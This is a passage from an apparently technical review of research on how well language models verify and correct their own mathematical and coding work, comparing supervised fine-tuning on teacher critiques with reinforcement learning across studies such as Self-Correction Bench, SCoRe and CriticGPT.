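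Recognising a fact takes much less work than checking a proof. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps and found 58% correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions, and on most problems it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

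The comparison is a weak test, however, because a verifier that accepted every step would agree with the mathematicians on all the correct steps and none of the incorrect ones, which would match the 58% without any checking. Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better, agreeing on 61% of all steps. But its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the incorrect ones, so it would be of little use for finding errors.

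Pandit and colleagues also noticed that the best verifiers were roughly the models best at solving hard problems, while the weaker ones marked almost everything correct. They suggest that a verifier may need some minimum problem-solving ability. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results if solving ability is necessary for checking but not sufficient.

### Errors that models leave alone in their own text

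A model may also be able to correct an error but fail to do so when the error appears in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In a simple example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the supplied answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but stopped right after it, without a correction, when it was in the model's reply.

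Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step solutions, and included both errors that language models had made and errors that Tsui inserted.

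The error is the same in both places, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. But the tested models had not made these errors themselves, so Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if someone else had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Changing the apparent author was not enough for the rest, perhaps because the models did not know how to catch them.

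Strong models may have an especially large share of errors like these. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that this is because strong models make few shallow errors, and the errors that remain are harder to fix.

The blind spot also has limited relevance to a separate verifier, which reads the solution in its prompt as if someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing a model's output in a fresh session for this reason, although it does not measure the blind spot itself. The verifier's critique, however, is its own text. When Qwen3-8B began its critique of the answer 54 with an impossible case, it made the kind of mistake that models tend to leave uncorrected. The student's own prefixes therefore matter somewhat, even if the errors in the solution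 are not the problem.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They use a number $\rho$ to describe whether a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or dies out as the model writes. In their theory, a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. A word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's effect on the internal state, a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, is greater than $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

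These two claims are inconsistent. When $\rho \ge 1$, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Yet Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait". The proof also ends with the opposite inequality to the one in the theorem. Petrova and Vejsiu also argue that SFT cannot teach self-correction, but their argument covers only training examples without errors, so it would not apply to critiques of wrong solutions.

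### Judging its own work, a relative's or a stranger's

If the apparent author were the whole problem, a model should judge its own solutions as well as anyone else's once they were attributed to someone else. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this with 37 models and nine benchmarks. The prompt always described the verifier as a teacher marking a student's answer, even when the verifier had written the answer.

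They measured how much a generator would gain if it kept producing solutions until the verifier accepted one. In the long run, this gain is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose a generator is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted solutions are right and the gain is 19 percentage points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, the gain falls to 3 points.

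Models gained least from judging their own solutions, somewhat more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, Lu and colleagues found that the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

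In two Qwen families, RL training for reasoning improved problem-solving and made the models much more useful for verifying other families' answers. But it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and they gained less from judging themselves. Chen and colleagues' largest student also became a better judge after it learned to solve problems, but the solutions it judged came from another model, so the improvement might not have carried over to its own.

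Some models already check their work as they write, which may explain part of the pattern. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by models distilled from R1, but in only 1–2% of those by two older model families. If the first check has already found the errors a model can find, a second check by the same model can add little. The distilled models gained very little from judging themselves. But Lu and colleagues had no base models to compare them with, so this does not show how distillation affected their judgement.

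A low score on a model's own work can also mean that its errors are hard for anyone to find. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Both caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three.

Even models from different companies do not fail independently. Davidson and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google about share prices, on which both companies' models were more than 90% accurate. The two failed together more than twice as often as they would have by chance. If each were wrong on 10% of questions, for example, one would be wrong on more than 20% of the questions the other missed, instead of 10%. Some of this overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for every model because little has been written about them. A teacher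 from another family is still likely to miss some of the student's errors, and its critiques would then teach the student to accept them.

### What "Wait" might be triggering

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. One of the models, Qwen3-14B, recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply when it worked without a long reasoning trace. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with its reasoning mode on.

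One word cannot supply the mathematics needed to correct an error, so the model must already have been able to do that mathematics. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) provides similar evidence. It traced how a model trained by RL on a single task checked its answers, and found similar components in the base model before RL. If SFT only has to trigger an existing ability, the training text may not need to match the student closely.

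Tsui's fine-tuning experiment supports this. In five ordinary SFT data sets, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces from one of these two sets, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own reply before training and 36.3% after.

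The student had not written any of this text, and more than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. Two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces also had blind spots that were 84.1% smaller, on average, than those of the models Tsui compared them with. So SFT on a teacher's traces can teach a model to correct errors in its own text, at least when someone else inserted them.

This test doesn't measure everything a verifier needs. Every item contains an error, so a model that treats everything as wrong loses no points for false alarms. A model also succeeds by reaching the right final answer, which it can do by solving the problem again without finding the mistake.

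The result may not extend to a model's own errors either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into reasoning traces and fine-tuned models to recognise and correct them. This did not significantly improve performance even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, even when the artificial errors covered their own well. Sometimes they flagged an error and then repeated it.

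Qwen3-8B did much the same on the counting problem, where it rejected the answer 54 and then calculated 54 again. A prompt to recheck its answer would have added little, because the model was already doing so.

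## The view that supervised critiques are enough when they are well made

The inserted errors that failed to teach self-correction may have been poor training data, and the same could be true of other supervised data. Several groups have therefore tried to ensure that each critique is accurate and identifies the real error. Their results suggest that SFT alone can teach a student to judge solutions when the critiques are good, even if a teacher wrote all of them.

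### Critiques written with the answer in view

Verifiers of mathematical solutions used to be classifiers, which read a solution and output a score with no explanation. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead used SFT to train models to write a critique and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct. A solution's score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled critiques. Their main test was best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions to a problem and the verifier picks the one with the highest score.

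For the school math problems in GSM8K, the critiques came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model that had also written the solutions. A developer could ask such a teacher to critique each solution and keep only the critiques that reach the right verdict. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many of these will still be poor, because a teacher that guesses is right half the time. Suppose the teacher finds the real error in 40% of wrong solutions and guesses on the rest. The filter keeps that 40% and half of the other 60%, so about 43% of the critiques it keeps are lucky guesses.

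They therefore also showed the teacher a reference solution that reached the known answer. If this raised the share of errors that the teacher really found to 90%, only 5% of the surviving critiques would be lucky guesses. They removed the reference from the prompt before training the student, since the student would not have one when checking new solutions. Verifiers trained on these critiques did much better than those trained on critiques written without a reference. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped, perhaps because their errors averaged out.

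The students were Gemma models, which are less capable than Gemini 1.0 Pro. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifier selected among 16 of Gemini's solutions, Gemini's score on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, raised the score on harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. It also chose better than Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to act as the judge, even though Gemini had written the verifier's training text.

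In these tests the Gemma models judged Gemini's solutions, but they judged a Gemma model's work in two word puzzles, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of words. Gemma-2B wrote the attempts, and a second copy of Gemma-2B learned to judge them by training on critiques that a simple program had written. The training lists had two to four words and the test lists had five or six. Using the second copy to select among the attempts raised the average score from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve. SFT on text a model didn't write can therefore teach it to catch its own errors, at least when checking breaks down into small mechanical questions, such as whether two neighbouring words are in the right order.

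Best-of-N selection uses only the probability of "Yes", so it does not test whether the critique makes sense. In one GSM8K problem, a songwriter spends 4 hours writing, 2 hours recording and 90 minutes editing, and the task is to find the percentage of time spent editing. The solution correctly gave the total as 7.5 hours, but then divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12%. The trained verifier rejected this answer, and its critique changed the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, which gives 20%. But the critique had also marked the total of 7.5 hours as wrong, recalculated it and got 7.5 again. A generator using this critique would have to identify which correction to ignore.

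### Filtering by step

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, ThinkPRM, to judge every step of a solution. They took solutions from PRM800K, a data set where people had marked each step of another model's work. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote critiques of these solutions without seeing a reference. Khalifa and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, its format was readable and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which contained about 8,000 step verdicts. Slightly over half of the critiques were of wrong solutions.

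Requiring the correct label on every step makes lucky guesses much rarer. Suppose the teacher that finds the real error in 40% of wrong solutions must also guess which of eight steps is at fault whenever it guesses "reject". Only one guess in 16 then passes the filter, and lucky guesses make up 9% of the surviving critiques instead of 43%. A critique can still pass if it labels every step correctly but gives a wrong reason for one of them.

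Khalifa and colleagues tested the filter by training two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter student as verifiers. They trained the first on 65,000 critiques that matched the human labels at every step, and the second on 128,000 critiques that only had to end in the right verdict. When they used each verifier to guide a search for solutions to competition problems, the first did substantially better, with about half as much training data.

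The main experiment used the 1,000 critiques to train QwQ itself and three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The models were tested on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error. The scores below are for its two hardest sets of problems, before and after training. F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that stays low if a verifier always gives the same verdict. Random verdicts would score 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on OmniMath. An unusable output contains no readable verdict, often because the model kept repeating itself or solved the problem instead of checking the solution.

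| Student | OlympiadBench F1 | Unusable outputs | OmniMath F1 | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.0 → 76.3 | 51.4% → 1.4% | 5.4 → 75.7 | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.8 → 73.4 | 18.2% → 1.1% | 45.7 → 74.0 | 20.9% → 1.4% |
| 14 billion | 72.8 → 87.3 | 13.3% → 2.3% | 67.8 → 85.7 | 18.6% → 2.3% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 50.6 → 73.1 | 7.9% → 15.1% | 55.5 → 73.2 | 10.9% → 7.9% |

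The smallest student gained about 70 points, but it started far below chance because more than half of its outputs were unusable. Fewer unusable outputs may also explain much of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain. On OlympiadBench, its share of unusable outputs fell by 11 percentage points while its F1 rose by 14.5.

QwQ's F1 on OlympiadBench rose by 22.5 points even though its unusable outputs became more common, so tidier output cannot explain the gain. Part of the gain may reflect a better procedure, because untrained QwQ already reached 65.4 when the prompt told it to look for the first faulty step before giving a verdict. The same prompt took the untrained 14-billion model to 77.7, which leaves about 10 points for training to explain. QwQ's gain is the only one that tidier output cannot explain, and it came from training QwQ on its own outputs, filtered by human labels.

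None of the four students wrote the solutions it judged, in training or on ProcessBench. The closest case was a best-of-N test in which the 14-billion-parameter verifier picked among solutions by Qwen2.5-14B, the model DeepSeek had built it from. It did at least as well as a classifier trained on all 712,000 human labels in PRM800K, roughly 90 times as many as ThinkPRM used. Even after step filtering, the verifier's own earlier text still influenced its judgments. Once ThinkPRM had called one step incorrect, it was more likely to call the later steps incorrect too.

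Careful filtering also works with far more data. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers with 8 and 20 billion parameters on 2.5 million examples, using repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the usual form of this method, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and SFT then trains it on the correct ones. The smaller verifier rivalled larger ones trained by RL, and the larger one beat specialised verifiers with more than 70 billion parameters. If the student wrote the training text, these results support SFT as a training method but do not show that text written by a teacher is good enough.

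### Critiques of the student's own attempts

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained students to solve a problem, check the answer and try again if the check failed, all in one output. It sampled five attempts at each problem from the student, had GPT-4 write the checks, and discarded any check with the wrong verdict. Each training example contained up to three failed attempts, each followed by its check, and then a correct attempt, with more attempts for problems the student found harder. The loss covered the checks and the final solution but not the failed attempts, so the student learned to respond to its errors without being trained to reproduce them.

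The type of check mattered. By default, GPT-4 and other models mostly checked an answer by solving the problem again. Ma and colleagues compared this with testing the answer in some other way, such as substituting it back into the problem, by training one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each type of check. On first attempts, the version that re-solved problems accepted 91% of right answers but rejected only 57% of wrong ones, while the version that tested answers in other ways accepted 83% and rejected 68%. Ma and colleagues chose the second type because they suspected that a student model that re-solves the problem is too easily influenced by its previous solution.

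Fine-tuning on 3,111 of these examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Most of that rise probably had little to do with checking, because the same number of ordinary reasoning traces from QwQ took the model to 80.2%. The method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 51.2% to 61.2%, compared with 60.4% for QwQ's traces. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 48.0% to 49.6%.

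Ma and colleagues also measured the checks directly. After SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged 67% of its wrong answers but turned only 6.5% of its wrong first answers into right final ones. Some of those problems may have been too hard for it however good its checks were. Across all attempts, its checks were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than that on first answers, both right and wrong, so they must have been less accurate on later attempts. Later attempts come from harder problems, which could explain the drop, but compounding errors would also produce one.

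Ma and colleagues use SFT as a first stage to introduce the behaviour, then rely on RL to make it effective. They tried two versions of RL, one that rewarded only the final answer and one that rewarded every attempt and every check. These raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score to 84.4% and 83.4%, and roughly doubled the share of wrong first answers that it corrected, to 13.6% and 12.2%. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, RL left that share close to the 20% reached after SFT, but the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, 3.9% or 5.4% instead of 8.4%.

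Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, tested a similar kind of distillation on an agent that types commands into a computer. At each step the agent, TMAX-9B, proposed eight commands, and a verifier, which was another copy of TMAX-9B, chose which one to run. They trained the verifier by SFT on 117,000 comparisons between pairs of commands, for which a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had written the reasoning, the scores and the preference.

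The agent completed 50.0% of its tasks without a verifier and 54.8% with an untrained copy of itself as the verifier. Distilling the verifier raised the rate to 57.1%, while using its teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the verifier raised it to 68.0%. Distillation closed about a fifth of the gap between the untrained verifier and the teacher. The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.6 Sol ranked all eight commands at once, while the student compared them in pairs. Distillation also helped agents with 4 and 27 billion parameters by 2 to 3 points. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of tasks, the distilled verifier did slightly worse than the untrained one.

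Training brought the student closer to its teacher's judgments. On stored runs of the agent, the two had the same preference in 75% of comparisons, up from 59%, and favoured the same command at 58% of steps, up from 39%. They agreed less often later in a run. Kang and colleagues had another model review the remaining disagreements and identify the student's clear mistakes. Two-thirds of these were about what a command would do, or whether it could run, in the current state of the computer. Distillation reduced such mistakes, but the student still had trouble predicting the effects of commands that its twin had proposed.

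Kang and colleagues also trained verifiers to output only their preference, with no reasoning. If long critiques make SFT fail because the student has to continue from its own text, these verifiers should do better than those that write out their reasoning. The 9-billion-parameter verifier completed more tasks without written reasoning, but so did the untrained 9-billion model. At 4 and 27 billion parameters, the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning did better.

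### Demonstrations against rewards

If the data matter more than the training algorithm, SFT should do about as well as RL when both learn from the same problems. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this on a synthetic task in which Qwen3-4B-Base had to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a count, sum or median. The experiment compared GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each sample relative to the others for the same prompt, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct solutions. On two of the three sets of prompts, both methods had the same 19,200 sampled solutions to work with. Chaudhry tuned the supervised method over 27 runs but did not tune GRPO.

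GRPO still scored higher on every set of prompts, by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. On prompts of mixed difficulty it reached 78.8%, against 69.6% for the supervised method and 67.3% for the untrained model. One possible reason is that the supervised method drew all its samples from the untrained model. On the prompts where GRPO led by 10.9 points, the supervised method recovered 3.2 of those points when Chaudhry drew fresh samples from the partly trained model in three rounds. The rest of the gap may come from GRPO's use of failed attempts, which the supervised method discards, or from its much more frequent sampling. This result is evidence against the idea that good data make RL unnecessary.

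Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got the opposite result on another task. Their student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, read settings and logs from failed AI training jobs and had to name the fault and correct the settings. A program graded each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The untrained model averaged 0.311. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for one pass through 1,200 correct demonstrations raised this to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO on the untrained model raised it only to 0.314. In a longer run, two passes of SFT gave 0.828, and 60 steps of GRPO on the untrained model gave 0.325. Adding 60 steps of GRPO after SFT raised the score only to 0.830, a difference that could be due to chance.

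The demonstrations were free of errors because they came from the program that generated the tasks, and the RL runs were short. But Sagtani and Garg also offer a reason for RL's small effect after SFT that would apply to verifiers. On most of the tasks that the fine-tuned model had not mastered, it got the same score on every sample, apparently because it repeated the same mistake. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group, so it had nothing to learn from on these tasks. If a student accepts the wrong answer 54 in all eight of its critiques, every critique gets a reward of 0 and the update is zero. The student could still learn from a teacher's critique of that answer.

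The same reasoning may explain why the two studies disagree. Given 64 tries, Chaudhry's untrained model could solve 98% of a sample of the test problems, so RL mainly had to make occasional successes reliable. Sagtani and Garg's untrained model may rarely have produced a good diagnosis for RL to reward, and so have needed demonstrations to learn how. Neither study trained a model to check its own work, since Chaudhry's model solved problems and Sagtani and Garg's diagnosed faults that a program had planted. For verifiers, the comparison between RL and demonstrations may depend on how often the student already catches its errors. RL can build on a check that works one time in eight, but a student whose checks never work needs another source to learn from.

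### Why a similar recipe failed elsewhere

Anyone who thinks well-made critiques are enough has to explain why Wu and Raghunathan's fine-tuned verifier brought no gain when a similar recipe worked for Zhang and colleagues. One difference is the task. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' verifier judged another model's solutions and only had to score a right solution higher than the wrong ones. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier had to find faults in solutions by the model it was built from and describe them well enough for that model to repair them. ThinkPRM's tests resemble the easier task, since they scored verdicts on other models' solutions. Ma and colleagues' student models faced the harder task, and after SFT Qwen2.5-Math-7B repaired few of its wrong answers.

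## Must the errors be the student's own?

Wu and Raghunathan's fine-tuned verifier had the student's own wrong solutions in its training prompts and still brought no gain, so including those errors is not sufficient, though it could still be necessary. In most experiments, using the student's own errors works better than using others, but the advantage is smaller when the experiment changes only whose errors are used.

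### Errors the student no longer makes

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model solve a problem, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it solve the problem again. The model got no hint about whether its first answer was right, so it had to judge that itself. In one example, the task was to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7, given that $n$ leaves a remainder of 2. A trained model reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying and got the right answer, 3.

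They tried two kinds of SFT on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using two-attempt traces that the same model had written before training. STaR keeps only the traces in which a wrong first attempt led to a right second one. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong attempt with a right one at the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. They also ran both methods with extra examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives percentages of 500 competition problems, and its last row is for an RL method, SCoRe.

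| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Net change | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extra examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extra examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

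Pair-SFT did best among the SFT methods, mainly because it left correct answers unchanged. It corrected barely more wrong answers than the untrained model. With the extra examples, it never changed a wrong answer to a correct one or the reverse.

To find out why, Kumar and colleagues followed a Pair-SFT model through training and tested it on two sets of first attempts. The model had written one set before training, and this set stayed fixed. It wrote the other set during training. As training went on, the model corrected more of the fixed attempts, including some on problems it had not trained on, but substantially fewer of the new ones.

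The training traces came from an earlier version of the student, not a teacher, and even that difference seems to have mattered. Another possible explanation is that training removed the easy mistakes and left the hard ones. However, Pair-SFT hardly changed the model's first-attempt accuracy (52.6% before, 52.4% after), so the mistakes would have had to become harder without becoming fewer.

Training a model on its own current mistakes was not enough to teach it to correct them. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary RL, in which the model always revised its current attempts, its first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them did not widen. The model soon learned to keep its first answer. On the training problems, leaving a right answer unchanged earns the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so the model has no incentive to learn to correct errors. They call this behaviour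 collapse, and conclude that on-policy data removes the mismatch between the errors in the training data and the model's own, but does not prevent collapse.

SCoRe deals with the collapse in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

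$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, a second attempt that repairs a wrong answer earns 3, one that keeps a right answer earns 1, and one that spoils a right answer earns −2. Over both attempts, a mistake and its repair then earn 3 while two right answers earn only 2, so the bonus could in principle encourage wrong first attempts. There is no sign that it did, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it.

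The net change of +4.4 points fell to +2.2 without the first stage, to +2.6 without the bonus, and to +2.2 when STaR replaced RL in the second stage. RL that trained only single attempts gave a net change of −2.4, although its first attempts were the most accurate, at 61.8%.

A programming test separates the student's own errors from another model's more clearly. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python problems and had it repair faulty programs by an older model, PaLM 2. It repaired 47.3% of them before this training, 59.8% after Pair-SFT and 60.6% after SCoRe. But when the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell 1.8 points between attempts after Pair-SFT, while it rose 3.0 points without the training and 12.2 points after SCoRe.

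Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that practice has to be on-policy. Pair-SFT's loss on the second test is only three of the 164 problems. The first test also used only faulty programs from PaLM 2, just as Tsui's test used only faulty items, whereas a model revising its own programs must also recognise the ones that work. Still, two methods that were almost equal at repairing another model's errors differed by 14 points at revising their own programs, so a test on other models' errors can miss the weakness that matters most for self-correction.

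### Inserted errors

Collecting fresh mistakes throughout training is expensive, so a developer might prefer to invent them. Wu and colleagues tried this, but their artificial errors failed to teach self-correction. They took the idea from self-driving cars, where engineers can shift the camera's viewpoint at random during training and teach the car to steer back to the middle of its lane.

Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers and fill in 4 × 4 Sudoku grids. The researchers trained one copy of each model only on correct worked solutions. They trained a second copy on data in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The loss covered the admission and the correction but not the wrong step.

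The artificial errors were realistic, at least for multiplication. Wu and colleagues based them on mistakes, such as forgetting a carry, that models made after training on correct solutions. They then took 100 traces with real errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for the first wrong step in each trace. For 95% to 99% of the traces, depending on the model, the draws included the model's exact error.

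In the test, the second copies continued traces that had been cut off right after the first error. That error was either artificial or a real one made by the first copy. On Sudoku, the Qwen model flagged 94% of artificial errors but only 8% of real ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model flagged 83% of artificial errors and 20% of real ones. The drop was smallest for Qwen on multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but Qwen corrected 99% of the artificial errors there and only 40% of the real ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a real error, it repeated the same wrong step. The training raised final accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

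The location of the errors may explain the result on multiplication. Missing examples cannot, because the artificial errors included nearly all the real ones. An artificial error is placed at a random step, usually one that the model would have got right, so the model can catch it by comparing the step with what it would have written itself. This comparison doesn't catch a real error, because the model would have written the same wrong step. If so, showing the student every type of error is not enough, and it needs to see each error in a place where it would make that error.

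Wu and colleagues did not train on real errors, so their experiment does not show whether these would have worked better. The real errors in their test also came from a sibling of the tested model rather than from the model itself.

Inserted errors did work for CriticGPT, a code critic that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. The researchers then trained CriticGPT by RL, using a reward model fitted to contractors' ratings of critiques. CriticGPT therefore learned from its own critiques, but people had made most of the errors in the code it reviewed.

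McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), they preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems.

Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the ratings were the cause. Raters who don't know what is wrong with a program disagree more about which critique is best, so the reward model learns less from their ratings. An inserted bug comes with a known location and an explanation, and in this case that seems to have mattered more than realism.

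Because of the mismatch, CriticGPT still learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, although searching over many candidate critiques partly made up for this. The natural bugs in the test were also relatively easy, because a person had already noticed each one. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT gave contractors no significant help in picking which of two ChatGPT programs worked on hard competition problems.

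McAleese and colleagues avoided that selection in another check by running the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed such answers without a critique, the figure was 6%.

CriticGPT was far larger than the models that Wu and colleagues used, and it learned from ratings of its own critiques instead of copying corrections. It also read finished code in its prompt, so the blind spot that Tsui found for errors in a model's own reply did not apply. Any of these differences could explain why inserted errors worked for CriticGPT but not for Wu and colleagues' models.

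*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such training carries over to increasingly unfamiliar errors. Its verifier judges a proposed software fix by writing tests for it. In the RL stage, the verifier was rewarded when its tests caught faulty fixes. These included fixes with faults introduced by fixed rules (such as changing a boundary value) or by a separate language model, as well as the student's own failed fixes. The table gives the percentage of faulty fixes that the verifier rejected on problems it had not trained on.

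| Source of the fault | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 72 | 80 | 91 |
| Rules not used in training | 64 | 73 | 84 |
| A model not used in training | 58 | 68 | 79 |
| Real mistakes by other systems | 51 | 62 | 74 |

Mohsin and colleagues attribute the fall in the trained verifier's rate from 91% to 74% to the growing distance from the training data. But the untrained model, which had practised on none of these faults, fell by 21 points, more than the trained verifier's 17. Real mistakes seem to be harder to catch regardless of training. SFT and RL together added 19 points to the untrained model's rate on the familiar faults and 23 points on the real mistakes, so the full benefit of training carried over to the real mistakes.

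They also compared verifiers trained on artificial faults from different sources. Verifiers trained only on rule-made faults caught 66% of newly generated faults. They caught 78% when a model related to the student had made the training faults, and 85% when a stronger, unrelated model had made them. When a model inserts faults deliberately, its skill at making them subtle seems to matter more than whether it is related to the student.

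The real mistakes in the table came from other systems, and a verifier's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch. In *Verification Mirage*, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

### A teacher takes over from the student

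*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares training students on their own errors with training them on a teacher's. The study used agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and can check their work by running commands too. In one run, a model called GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that $n + m = m + n$. Its first complete version failed to compile, and the error message identified the faulty step. The model fixed that step and compiled the proof again.

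Luo and colleagues began by measuring how well ten agents check their work on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three language models read the record of each run and marked when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it. On 20 runs that people also reviewed, the three models' marks were right 77% to 87% of the time.

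The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs, although the software that ran them did not prompt them to. On average they detected 61.43% of their wrong solutions, and they repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. Finding no error was weak evidence that a solution was right, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed a check were correct.

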